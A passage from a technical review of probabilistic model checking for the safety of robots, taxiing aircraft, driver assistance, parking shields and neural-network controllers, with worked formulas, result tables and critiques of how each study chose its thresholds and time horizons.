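- The expected cost of an unnoticed snag, which is 10 times its probability, stays below a limit that the paper leaves open.

A further requirement is that the robot resolve as many snags as possible, with no numerical threshold. The hazards come from an earlier hazard analysis, but the paper gives no reasons for 0.1, 0.9 or 0.95. The second and third requirements are about task success. The first is an awkward measure of safety because a robot could meet it by continuing when a sleeve is caught on someone's arm, even though aborting is often the safest response.

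The printed PRISM code has two further problems. After an abort, the modelled robot goes home and eventually tries again, until it succeeds. As long as each attempt has some chance of success, the robot eventually finishes with probability 1, so the second requirement holds however often it fails first. The code also needs one more transition than `MAX_TIME_TRAJ` to register that dressing is complete, so the probability of finishing in time, which the third requirement concerns, is always 0. A horizon or a careful count of steps would reveal mistakes like these.

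For the unnoticed snag, Rafiq and colleagues give the formula

(99 − 98 p2 − 100 p2 p3) / (100 − 88 p2),

where p2 is the probability that the robot detects a possible snag at a given step, and p3 is the probability that it then keeps watching without acting. With p3 at 0.1, raising p2 from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the probability of an unnoticed snag from 0.80 to 0.43. This agrees with the paper's main finding, that better detection greatly reduces the risk.

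Working through the printed code gives the same formula if the planned dressing time is two steps and the robot dresses without a snag in only one step in ten. Real dressing is presumably smoother, so 0.43 isn't an estimate of the risk a person would face. In the code, every unnoticed snag also leads to an abort, so the abort probability in this example is at least 0.43, more than four times the limit.

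The paper's risk map marks a "safety threshold" at 0.5 and a "critical risk" line at 0.8, again without giving reasons. It is also hard to read as a map of probabilities. It shows a high p3 as dangerous, but in the formula a higher p3 lowers the risk, because a robot that watches a snag until the planned time runs out counts as having finished. At p2 = 0.9 and p3 = 1, the formula returns −3.8 because the probabilities of leaving the watching state add up to more than 1. The map uses a normalised version of the formula, which may hide this.

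### A farm robot with a harmful lamp

*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest definition of harm to a person. It models a robot that drives along the rows of a strawberry farm and kills mildew with ultraviolet light, which injures human eyes. The model divides the robot's surroundings into a green zone more than 7 metres away, a yellow zone from 3 to 7 metres and a red zone within 3 metres. It counts an injury when a person is in the red zone while the robot is moving from one row to the next. An earlier hazard analysis had found the move between rows to be the riskiest moment, because someone can approach from the side without the robot detecting them.

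This definition is strict because it counts a single step into the red zone as an injury, however long the exposure lasts. But it is also lenient, because it doesn't count an injury when a person walks up to the lamp in the middle of a row.

The property is

`P=? [ F (shuman=inRed & srobot=transitionRow & ticks=t) ]`

where `ticks` is a clock in the model. In Ye and Woodcock (2024), in *RoboCertProb*, which describes the language the team used to write its properties, the clock stops at 20 and t runs from 1 to 19. With twelve scenarios, that makes 12 × 19 = 228 queries. One more, to check that the model never gets stuck, would account for the total of 229. PRISM needed just a few minutes for all of them. Neither paper gives a reason for the 20 ticks or states how long a tick lasts.

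The query uses `ticks=t`, so it gives the probability that the person is in danger at exactly tick t, not within t ticks. The sum of a scenario's 19 probabilities is only an upper bound on the risk over the whole period, because a person who stays in the red zone for three ticks counts three times. The largest of the 19 is a lower bound. If every probability were 0.01, the risk over the 19 ticks could be anything from 0.01 to 0.19. Writing `ticks<=t` instead would have given the bounded property directly.

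The scenarios vary the person's behaviour and the quality of the robot's detector. A person who deliberately walks up to the robot always takes the next step closer. A person who knows the risk moves into the green and yellow zones with probability 0.5 each and into the red zone with probability 0.3. A "normal" detector detects a person with probability 0.4 in the green zone and 0.7 in the yellow zone, while a high-performance one does so with probability 0.99 in both. These probabilities are assumptions, chosen to compare designs before the detector was built.

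Without a working detector, the probability of injury was above 0.1. With the normal detector it was above 0.01, about a tenfold reduction, and the high-performance detector gave a hundredfold reduction. Adam and colleagues match these reductions to safety integrity levels 1 and 2. Making people more aware of the danger also reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level by itself.

The hundredfold reduction is smaller than a quick calculation suggests. If the high-performance detector checked each zone once, and the two checks were independent, it would miss the person both times with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000. Perhaps the modelled person can sometimes move on before the detector and the robot have responded, since the three run at their own pace between ticks. If so, the timing assumptions matter as much as the detector's accuracy, and a better detector would help little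 once timing becomes the limit.

The team later built the detector. *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) reports 94% accuracy in indoor tests, compared with a requirement of 70% that it traces to the PRISM study. The 70% matches the normal detector's performance in the yellow zone, so 94% meets the level used for the tenfold reduction but not the 99% used for the hundredfold one. The accuracy was also measured on a set of images, and may differ from the chance of noticing a person who walks out from behind a row of plants at night.

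The properties checked for the controller that responds to the detector do not use probabilities. Each detection must lead to the right action within two time units. For anyone in the red zone, that action is turning off the lamp and stopping the robot. This check covers every case in which the detector reports a person, but not cases in which it misses one.

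## What was verified for cars and taxiing aircraft?

The check on the farm robot's controller covered only people the robot detected. For a car or an aircraft that steers by camera, misread images are a main source of danger, so several studies included the vision system's error rates in their models.

### Replacing a camera with a table of errors

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aeroplane on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the line and which way it is pointing. A simple controller then steers the plane left, right or straight ahead.

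A model checker can't represent every possible image, let alone 24 layers of network. The team therefore removed the camera and the network from the model and put in a table of how often the network makes each mistake. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the true answer and counted the results in a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
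|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

"Straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of the centre line. The first row contains 7,035 images, so when the modelled plane points straight, the estimate is correct with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. It is "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. A second matrix supplies the probabilities for position, which the model divides into five strips, each 3.2 metres wide. TaxiNet put 62% of the images in the correct strip and gave the correct heading for 70%.

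At each step, the resulting Markov chain draws an estimate at random from the matrices, the controller picks an action by fixed rules, and the plane moves. For example, if the plane is centred and straight but the estimate is "centred, pointing left", the controller turns right, and the plane ends up one strip to the right, pointing right.

The plane fails if it is more than 8 metres from the centre line, which would put it past the edge of the taxiway, or more than 35 degrees off its heading, which would make it hard to manoeuvre. Both limits came from the team's industrial partner.

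### Counting the control cycles

The two properties are `P=? [ F cte=-1 ]` and `P=? [ F he=-1 ]`, where `cte` is the distance from the centre line (cross-track error), `he` is the heading error and −1 marks a failure. Both are queries with no threshold and no time limit. The horizon is in the model, where a counter `k` starts at 1 and goes up by one each time the plane moves. The plane can move only while `k<N`, so N allows N − 1 control cycles: 29 when N is 30, and three when N is 4. (One cycle takes five transitions, so writing `F<=29` instead would cover not quite six cycles.)

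Working through the printed code, for a plane that starts centred and straight, gives these failure probabilities:

| Cycles | Run-time check | Leaves the taxiway | Turns too far | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 0.0091 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| 3 | yes | 0.0040 | 0.0076 | 0.012 |
| 29 | no | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 29 | yes | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The two kinds of failure add up because a run ends at the first one.

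Nearly all of the 0.0091 comes from one path. In the first cycle the controller wrongly turns right, with probability 0.266, mostly because the network misclassifies "straight" as "left". The plane is now one strip to the right and pointing right. It should turn back, but with probability 0.199 it goes straight into the outermost strip, and then with probability 0.172 it goes straight again and leaves the taxiway. The probability of this path is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.0091.

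After the first few cycles, the risk settles at about 2.3% per cycle without the check and 1.2% with it, so the choice of N largely determines the answer. The paper gives neither a reason for choosing 30 nor the length of a cycle. By contrast, *SAVER* (2024), which uses random sampling instead of model checking, gives its taxiing test a physical horizon. A small Cessna starts 5 metres off the centre line and taxis 100 metres in 20 seconds, at 5 metres per second. It had to finish within 1 metre of the line with probability at least 0.9, and it failed to meet this requirement when the images were deliberately corrupted.

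A 46% chance of failing within 29 steering commands would be unacceptable in a real plane, but the model probably overstates the risk. In the model, a single wrong turn always moves the plane into the next strip, while a real plane would drift more gradually and might correct its course first. The comparison between the two versions of the system is more useful than either version's failure probability.

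### Throwing out suspicious images

The run-time check in the table applies rules about the values of individual neurons in TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 5,554 separate test images to extract rules that identify images on which the network tends to be wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. The system aborts after ten discarded images in a row.

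Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. On those, the probability of reading a straight heading correctly rises from 0.675 to 0.727. This modest improvement cuts the failure probability over three cycles by more than half, because the plane usually fails only after several misreadings in a row.

In the model, the check causes an abort in any given cycle with a probability of only 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. That figure assumes that each image fails independently of the others. At dusk or with a dirty lens, the tenth image would probably fail for the same reason as the first, and the plane would stop far more often.

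### Confidence intervals for three cycles

The 0.675 is estimated from 7,035 images, so its 95% margin of error is only about 0.01. But the images are unevenly spread, with the fewest where the plane is closest to leaving the taxiway. The central strip has 4,084 images and the far left strip has only 398. TaxiNet classified 101 of those 398 correctly, or 25%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

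The team used a tool called FACT to calculate how this uncertainty affects the failure probability. Like the dressing robot's software, FACT first computes an algebraic formula for that probability. It then uses the image counts to find the formula's range of values at confidence levels from 0.95 to 0.99.

The formula grows quickly with the horizon. FACT reached only N = 4 within a two-hour limit, whereas PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for a query at N = 30. The intervals therefore cover three control cycles, and there are none for the much larger 29-cycle probabilities. Even reaching N = 4 required deleting every transition that never occurred in the data, which treats unseen mistakes as impossible. At N = 3, the only case the team could compute both with and without those transitions, deleting them made very little difference.

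The intervals also assume that the images are representative of what the camera will capture and that this doesn't change over time. Widening the intervals doesn't help if the plane taxis at night and most of the images show daytime.

### Light and dark

Watson, Alur and colleagues split the taxiway images by lighting in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). TaxiNet's heading estimates were 91% accurate on bright images and 54% accurate on dark ones. When the plane was centred and straight, the network classified 499 dark images correctly and 621 wrongly, as centred but pointing left.

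They built one Markov chain for each lighting condition and checked sequences of 20-step scenarios with PRISM. The plane starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the worst possible starting position. Two scenarios in a row, 40 steps in total, gave:

| Lighting | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
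| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model, which mixes lighting conditions as the 2023 study did, overstates the risk in good light tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. An operator who saw only the pooled figure of 0.307 would have no reason to take the obvious precaution of restricting the system to daylight.

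The pooled figure is also lower than the 0.46 from the 2023 model, despite a longer horizon and a less favourable start. The two models differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that the earlier one treated errors in position and heading as independent for simplicity, while Watson and colleagues counted them together. If so, this small simplification changed the result far more than sampling error would.

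The follow-up also covers journeys of unknown length. Suppose that a scenario fails with probability at most ε whenever the plane starts it in reasonably good shape, and that a plane which survives also ends it that way. Then the failure probability over k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For bright light, Watson and colleagues proved this with ε = 0.01, which bounds the failure probability at 0.096 for ten scenarios, or 200 steps. If bright and dark scenarios can come in any order, their example has ε = 0.306, and the bound, though still valid, reaches 0.84 after only five scenarios.

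Watson and colleagues applied the same method to a simulated model race car that senses the track walls with a laser. The car failed with probability up to 0.338 on four left turns in a row, 0.069 on four right turns and 0 on straight track. Failure includes taking more than 30 steps over a segment, so these figures count slow runs as well as crashes. Watson and colleagues advise taking their probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so simplified.

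### Emergency braking with honest error bars

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes the uncertainty directly in the model. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes if its vision system detects the obstacle. The car fails if it comes within 5 metres of the obstacle. The property sets no time limit, but every run ends because the car always either stops or gets too close.

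The chance of detection depends on distance, so the method groups distances into bins and estimates a detection probability for each. It then replaces each estimate with a range, in two steps:

- It computes a confidence interval from the number of images in the bin. For 95% confidence in the final result with ten bins, each interval needs 99.5% confidence, because an error in any one of them could spoil the result.
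- It widens the interval by the amount that detection changes between the near and far ends of the bin, which it estimates by fitting a smooth curve to all the data.

PRISM accepts the ranges directly and computes the worst and best cases over all their values, so it does not need the algebraic formula that stopped FACT after three cycles.

The second step, widening the confidence intervals, mattered in a test with a simulated detector. The car started 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the detector detected the obstacle with probability 0.18 at 50 metres, 0.5 at 35 and 0.88 at 15. The full method's range contained the true safety probability for every bin width tried. Without the widening, the range contained it only for very small bins, because a plain confidence interval describes the detector's average performance over a bin, and the detector performs worse than that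 average at the far end of a wide bin.

This test favored the method, because the simulated detector followed exactly the type of curve that the method fits. The guarantee depends on the curve matching how detection actually changes with distance. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the ranges also remained reliable with a real object detector in the CARLA driving simulator, where simpler methods did worse.

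### When the driver is the uncertain part

The driver may be the least predictable part of a car with driver assistance. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) models the driver with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, perception and movement, including their limits. The modelled driver steers, tracks other cars and decides whether to change lane. It is more likely to change lane when the time gap to the car ahead is smaller, and it judges distances with random error.

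The scenario is a 500-metre stretch of two-lane road. The driver is travelling at 25 metres per second, and another car 50 metres ahead is travelling at a steady 15. If nobody reacts, they collide after five seconds. The safety query computes the probability of `F crash` with no time limit. The horizon is instead the end of the road, which is 20 seconds away at the initial speed.

Without assistance, the driver crashes with probability 0.489. The assistance system can suggest changing lanes, staying in the same lane or slowing down, and it can make small corrections to steering and acceleration. PRISM searches the resulting MDP for the policy with the lowest crash probability, which is 0.242. In the paper's example run, the system helps the driver change lanes early.

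The crash probability of 0.489 can't be realistic, because real drivers don't crash about half the times they catch up with a slower car. The paper leaves validation against driving data to future work. In its model, the best assistance halves the risk to 0.242, and the quartiles of the crash probability also fell across 100 randomly chosen scenarios. How much the suggestions help depends on how often the driver follows them, and the paper doesn't state the compliance rate used to get 0.242.

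A second property, `(!crash) U (x=500 & t<=21)`, is used to find the probability of reaching the end of the road within 21 seconds without crashing. Eiras and colleagues don't explain why they chose 21 seconds. In the scenario above, the slower car would be only 365 metres along the road by then, so a driver who stays safely behind it always misses the deadline. Maximising this probability therefore favours assistance that encourages overtaking.

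Eiras and colleagues include a sample formula that requires the probability of ever coming too close to another car to be below 0.001. They use it only to show how PCTL works and never check it. Even the assisted driver's crash probability is 242 times higher than this threshold.

### A shield for automated parking

The studies described so far check a system in advance. A shield uses the same calculations at run time to override actions that look too dangerous. To apply a shield to the taxiing problem, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reformulates it as an MDP in which each manoeuvre works as intended with probability 0.9.

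Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, describes a shield for a car that drives itself around a car park with pedestrians. A learned controller follows a planned path. Before each throttle or brake command takes effect, the shield looks up the highest probability of avoiding a collision over the next k steps if the car carries out that command. It compares this with the same probability for the safest command available, and lets the command through if

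P(safe after this command) ≥ λ × P(safe after the safest command).

The shield accepts a command if its probability of avoiding a collision is at least λ times that of the safest command, where λ is between 0 and 1. Otherwise it substitutes a safer command. At λ = 0 the shield allows everything, and at λ = 1 it allows only the safest commands. If λ is 0.6 and the safest command avoids a collision with probability 0.75, the threshold is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The threshold therefore falls as the situation gets worse. A fixed threshold of 0.6 would be stricter here, but in a bad enough situation no command would meet it.

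Tempest, a variant of Storm for making shields, computes the table of allowed commands in advance. The thesis doesn't give the values of λ and k used for parking or explain the choice, although they determine how much risk the car may take and how far ahead it looks.

Whatever the values, λ doesn't limit the risk of the whole drive. The thesis proves this with a small MDP. In a version with numbers, suppose λ is 0.9 and the car can either stop or creep forward. Stopping leads to a collision with probability 0.01 and otherwise ends the danger. Creeping forward leads to a collision with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the car where it was. If the car creeps forward once and then stops, it stays safe with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. This is exactly λ times the 0.99 for stopping at once, so the shield allows the car to creep forward, and will allow it again at every later step. A car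 that keeps creeping forward has a collision within 20 steps with probability 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88. The risk builds up because the shield evaluates each command on the assumption that the car will take the safest actions afterwards, which the controller may never do.

The pedestrian model may underestimate the danger a few seconds ahead. At every step the modelled pedestrian picks a new random speed and direction. Children move most erratically, followed by adults and then elderly people. Someone who moves like this mostly stays near one spot, whereas a real pedestrian who steps out in front of a car usually keeps walking.

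Cano Córdoba tested the shield in a driving simulator with 20 arrangements of pedestrians, for 20 seconds each, and compared it with a standard automatic emergency brake:

| Average over the runs | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.07 |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | n/a |
| Brake pedal use (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
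| Jerk, a measure of discomfort (m/s³) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

The shield alone gave a smoother ride at a similar distance from pedestrians, but the results varied so much between runs that the differences are uncertain. Using both systems led to the most braking. The thesis doesn't report a collision count, and 20 runs would be too few to measure a small risk. Even if none of them had a collision, the true rate could be as high as 14% per run.

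## What could be verified when a neural network is the controller?

TaxiNet only estimates where the aeroplane is, and fixed rules steer it. If a neural network picks the actions, a table of estimation errors isn't enough, because the analyst has to know what the network would do in every state the system could reach.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took on this problem for networks that learn by trial and error. The follow-up by Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, states it in almost the textbook form. For every allowed starting state s,

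Pr(failure within k steps from s) ≤ p_safe,

where k is the horizon and p_safe is the threshold. Both studies assume an exact model of the physics with no randomness in it. Chance enters through faults in the 2020 study and through the network's own random choices in the 2022 one.

Checking a single starting state is easy. If each step has two possible outcomes, seven steps give at most 2^7 = 128 paths, and a computer can follow them all. But a pendulum can start at any angle within a range, so there are infinitely many starting states, and checking a million of them would still leave gaps between them.

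### Regions instead of states

Bacci and Parker's solution is an abstraction, a simpler model in which each state stands for a whole region of real states. Here is a small example. A trolley runs along a rail and falls off if it reaches 9.5 metres. The network moves it forward 1 metre if it is below 8 metres, and back 1 metre otherwise. With probability 0.2, a fault repeats the move within the same step. The trolley starts anywhere from 7 up to 9 metres, which gives two regions:

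- **Region A, 7 to 8 metres.** A normal move ends in region B. A repeated move ends between 9 and 10 metres. Some of that range is past the end of the rail, so the method counts all of it as failure. The upper bound for one step is 0.2.
- **Region B, 8 to 9 metres.** A normal move ends in region A and a repeated one between 6 and 7 metres. The upper bound is 0 for one step and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for two.

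These upper bounds are sound because the abstraction includes every real move. Wherever the trolley starts, each of its possible moves ends inside one of the listed ranges, with the same probability, and any range that touches a failure state counts as failure. The abstraction can therefore overestimate the probability of failure but never underestimate it. For example, a trolley at 7.7 metres fails in the next step with probability 0.2. A trolley at 7.2 metres can't fail in the next step, because even a repeated move takes it only to 9.2 metres, but its upper bound is also 0.2. Cutting region A in half at 7.5 metres would remove this overestimate.

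Suppose the analyst merges A and B into one region to save memory. The network moves the trolley forward in one half and back in the other, so the merged state has two possible behaviours, and the model becomes an MDP. The choice between them represents uncertainty about which half the trolley is in. Taking the maximum over the choices covers both halves, so the result is still sound.

The merged model's bound is also looser. After a normal move from A, the trolley is in B, where it will back away from the edge. The merged model does not distinguish A from B, so taking the maximum lets the trolley behave as if it were still in A. Over two steps this gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, although no real starting position has a failure probability above 0.2. Over seven steps the upper bound is 0.79, while the failure probability from the worst real starting position is 0.54.

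In the trolley example, the switch at 8 metres is given. For a real network, the verification method has to find where the network switches between actions, because the weights don't show this directly. Bacci and Parker compute bounds on the network's output over a whole box of states. If the bounds show that the network always picks a certain action in that box, or never does, the box needs no further splitting. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the check on each half.

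### Seven steps of balancing a pole

The 2020 experiments used two standard test problems for learning algorithms. In one, the controller pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. In the other, called cartpole, it moves a cart left or right to balance a pole on top, and fails if the pole leans too far to recover or the cart leaves fixed limits. Each controller was a network with three layers of 64 neurons, and a fault repeated each action with probability 0.2.

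| | Pendulum | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in a state | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| MDP states | about 160,000 | about 75,000 |
| Time needed | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

Bacci and Parker mapped the upper bound across the starting states instead of fixing a value for p_safe. Part of the pendulum's map had an upper bound of zero, which would meet any threshold. Fifty rounds of splitting regions uncovered more such areas but also raised the number of MDP states to about 225,000.

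Seven steps is a very short time for these tasks. The networks had trained on attempts lasting up to 1,000 steps. In the standard versions of the tasks, a step lasts 0.05 seconds for the pendulum and 0.02 seconds for the cart. If Bacci and Parker kept those settings, the results cover 0.35 seconds of balancing for the pendulum and 0.14 seconds for the cart.

### Upper bounds from 0.031 to 0.62 for the same task

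The networks in the 2022 study choose actions at random. In a given state, one might brake with probability 0.7 and accelerate with probability 0.3. These probabilities vary within a region of states, so the abstraction gives each action a range of probabilities, much as Cleaveland and colleagues did for their obstacle detector. The analysis then computes the worst case over all the ranges.

Bacci and Parker tried verifying neural network controllers on three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, keeping a car from running into the one ahead, and keeping a pendulum upright.

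| Task | Hidden layers | Horizon | Lowest upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 × 32 neurons | 20 steps | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 2 × 64 neurons | 7 steps | 0.031 |
| Pendulum | 2 × 64 neurons | 6 steps | 0.057 |

According to the paper, these were typically the longest horizons that could be checked within three hours. Most of that time went into building the abstraction rather than solving it. The pendulum result covers only starting states very close to upright, and attempts at a finer abstraction ran out of time.

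The analyst has several choices to make about the abstraction. Regions can be rectangles, octagons or custom shapes with sides that follow the network's decisions more closely. The analyst also decides how much an action's probability may vary within a region before the algorithm splits it. Finally, an optional shortcut merges a new region into an older one that contains it, which saves time but can cause the same trouble as merging the trolley's two regions. For cruise control, the twelve combinations gave these upper bounds:

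| Allowed variation | Merging | Rectangles | Octagons | Custom shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | no | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 0.078 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

All twelve numbers are valid upper bounds on the failure probability, so the true probability is at most 0.031, and most of the 0.62 bound comes from the method rather than the controller. The 0.031 bound took 152 minutes to compute, compared with 29 for the 0.62 bound. If the threshold were 0.05, three of the twelve combinations would show that the controller meets it and the other nine would be inconclusive. A reader could easily mistake the 0.62 bound for evidence that the car is dangerous.

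For the bouncing ball with a wide range of starting states, rectangles and merging gave an upper bound of 0.63, while octagons gave 0. The true probability must therefore be 0, and the 0.63 was entirely an artefact of using rectangles and merging.

Nobody can tell from these results how far the upper bound of 0.031 is above the true value, because the method doesn't produce a lower bound. Simulating the controller many times would give a rough estimate of the gap.

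### How long are seven steps?

Bacci and Parker don't state how long a step of the cruise-control task lasts, but the speeds, distances and acceleration they give limit how long it can be. The car ahead drives at a steady 28 metres per second. The controlled car starts 3 to 10 metres behind it, at 26 to 32 metres per second, and can accelerate or brake at only 1 metre per second squared.

In the worst starting state, the car is 3 metres behind the vehicle ahead and travelling at 32 metres per second. Even if the car brakes the whole time, the gap after t seconds is 3 − 4t + t²/2 metres, which reaches zero after about 0.84 seconds, so no controller could prevent a collision. An upper bound of 0.031 that covers every starting state can be correct only if the seven steps end before then, which means each step lasts less than about 0.12 seconds.

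This makes the 0.031 much less reassuring. With a one-second horizon, the correct collision probability for the worst starting state would be 1, whatever the network did. By the same calculation, a collision is unavoidable from about one-twelfth of the range of starting states. The horizon ends before the worst of these collisions happens, so the result mostly shows that the car doesn't crash in the first fraction of a second.

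### Ways around the step limit

Verifying a neural network controller over long horizons is still hard. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls scalability the main bottleneck for checks that cover more than one decision. Overestimates tend to grow with the horizon, and methods that look for the worst case either miss rare failures over long periods or exaggerate them. The field has no standard benchmarks for such checks, so it is hard to say how much the achievable horizon has grown since 2022.

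One option is to drop probabilities. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying reinforcement learning up to infinity*, look for a set of safe states that the controller can never leave. If they find one, the system is safe for all time. They consider checks over finite time to be of limited use for systems that run indefinitely. But this approach can't help with a system that has some small chance of failing, which is the case probability thresholds are meant for.

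*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) aims to prove that, with probability at least ρ, a system reaches its goal without ever entering an unsafe state, with no limit on the number of steps. The method trains a second network, the certificate, which assigns a positive number to every state. This number must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state. It must also fall on average at each step until the system reaches the goal or the number reaches 1/(1 − ρ).

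A gambler who starts with one dollar and always plays at unfavourable odds has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever having a million dollars. Similarly, if the certificate is at least 1,000,000 in every unsafe state, the system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever entering an unsafe state.

The hard part is checking the certificate at every point of a continuous space. A program checks a grid of points and uses a limit on the certificate's steepness to cover the points in between. A certificate that climbs from 1 to 1,000,000 is very steep and needs an extremely fine grid. Badings and colleagues therefore work with its logarithm, which only has to climb from 0 to about 13.8. This let them verify success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

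That is a far smaller failure probability than any upper bound above zero in the 2022 study, and it has no time limit. The method still needs a known model of the physics and the noise. It may also adjust the controller during the search, so the certified network isn't always the one the engineer started with. If the search finds no certificate, the controller could still be safe.

For controllers that steer by camera, *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) verifies a random sample of N starting states, rather than all of them, over K steps each. It then uses a statistical inequality to estimate what share of all starting states is safe. The estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²), so a margin of 0.01 with 95% confidence requires about 18,400 starting states.

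If all of them pass, the conclusion is that at least 99% of starts are safe for K steps. This percentage describes how often the system starts in a bad place, whereas p_safe limits the chance of failure from each start, including the worst one.

### Hundreds of steps with a countable set of states

Much longer horizons can be verified if the states are discrete, such as whole units in stock or squares on a grid. The tool COOL-MC begins at one starting state, computes the network's action there, adds every possible next state, and repeats this for each added state until it finds no new ones. Storm then checks the resulting ordinary Markov chain. Because the network is not abstracted, the answer is exact for the model apart from rounding.

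*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied the tool to a network that orders blood platelets for a blood bank, where the failure state is an empty stock. A second *COOL-MC* paper (Gross, 2026) checked a network that plans maintenance for three bridges. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, November 2026) used the tool on small networks for a taxi, a slippery grid and a simplified stock market.

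| | Platelets | Bridges | November study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 3 × 256 neurons | 4 × 512 neurons | at most 2 × 32 neurons |
| States | 5,209 | 27,856 | at most 16,496 |
| Horizon | 200 steps, in the formula | 20 years, in the model | no step limit |
| Failure probability | 0.029 | 0.0355 | 0 or 0.178, depending on the task |
| Lowest possible | about 3 × 10^-10 | 0 | the same |

The number of states limits the method. The size of the network hardly matters, because the tool only has to run the network once per state. The tool also requires a discrete set of actions and a network that has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state.

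In the platelet model, each day has two steps, order and demand, so 200 steps cover 100 days. The trained network is about 90 million times more likely to run out of platelets than the best possible policy. Storm computed that optimum from the full model of 1,684,220 states, so the network isn't needed for a problem of this size. Gross argues that COOL-MC is useful for larger problems, where the full model doesn't fit in memory but the part reachable under the network's policy does.

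The bridge study has a good test of whether a network exploits its 20-year horizon. Failures after year 20 don't count, so a network could learn to neglect the bridges towards the end. Gross altered the network's input so that it always indicated one of the last four years, and the failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.075. The deterioration rates are largely invented, so neither number describes real bridges, but the increase suggests that the network does less to prevent failures when its input indicates that the end is near.

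### Networks written by a language model

Instead of training the networks, the November study had two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, read the PRISM model and the property and write out every weight. Storm then computed the probability that the resulting policy succeeds. If that probability was too low, the language model received the result and could edit the weights. In all 18 main runs, the first network already achieved the best possible probability.

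Gross also set a safety requirement for the taxi, which must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel:

`P>=1 [ !(passenger & fuel<4) U jobs_done=2 ]`

All six runs ended with a network that met the requirement. In one of them, the language model first corrected the network against a list of the best actions, which raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 98.4% of states but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0. Accuracy counts every state equally, including those the taxi never visits, so a highly accurate network can still take a single wrong action on the taxi's route that makes every trip fail. After one round of feedback from Storm, the network met the requirement again.

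Gross then gave a third job to six of the taxi networks that had completed two jobs with probability 1. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two did so with probability 0. The two-job property covers behavior only until the second job ends, so checking it could not show what the networks would do afterward.

### When the network is itself a language model

Discrete states don't help much if there are too many of them. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, checked a small version of GPT-2 that plans how to manufacture a part. The model writes one token at a time, typically a single operation such as milling or grinding. Each unfinished plan is a state, and each added token is a step. The vocabulary has only 53 tokens, but a 20-step horizon allows about 3 × 10^34 sequences.

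Spieker and colleagues drop every token with a probability below 0.5%, along with any plan whose total probability falls below 1 in 10,000. They add up the probability of everything they dropped or cut off at 20 tokens. The true probability of an event lies between the value PRISM computes for the remaining plans and the same value plus this total.

One property that Spieker and colleagues check concerns plans with operations in the wrong order, such as finishing a surface before cutting the part to shape. They point out that even if PRISM returns a probability of zero for such plans, some could be among the dropped plans. The total probability of the dropped plans also limits which thresholds anyone can verify. If it is 2%, the upper bound on the probability of a wrongly ordered plan is at least 2%, even if the model never produces one.

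## How were the time horizons chosen?

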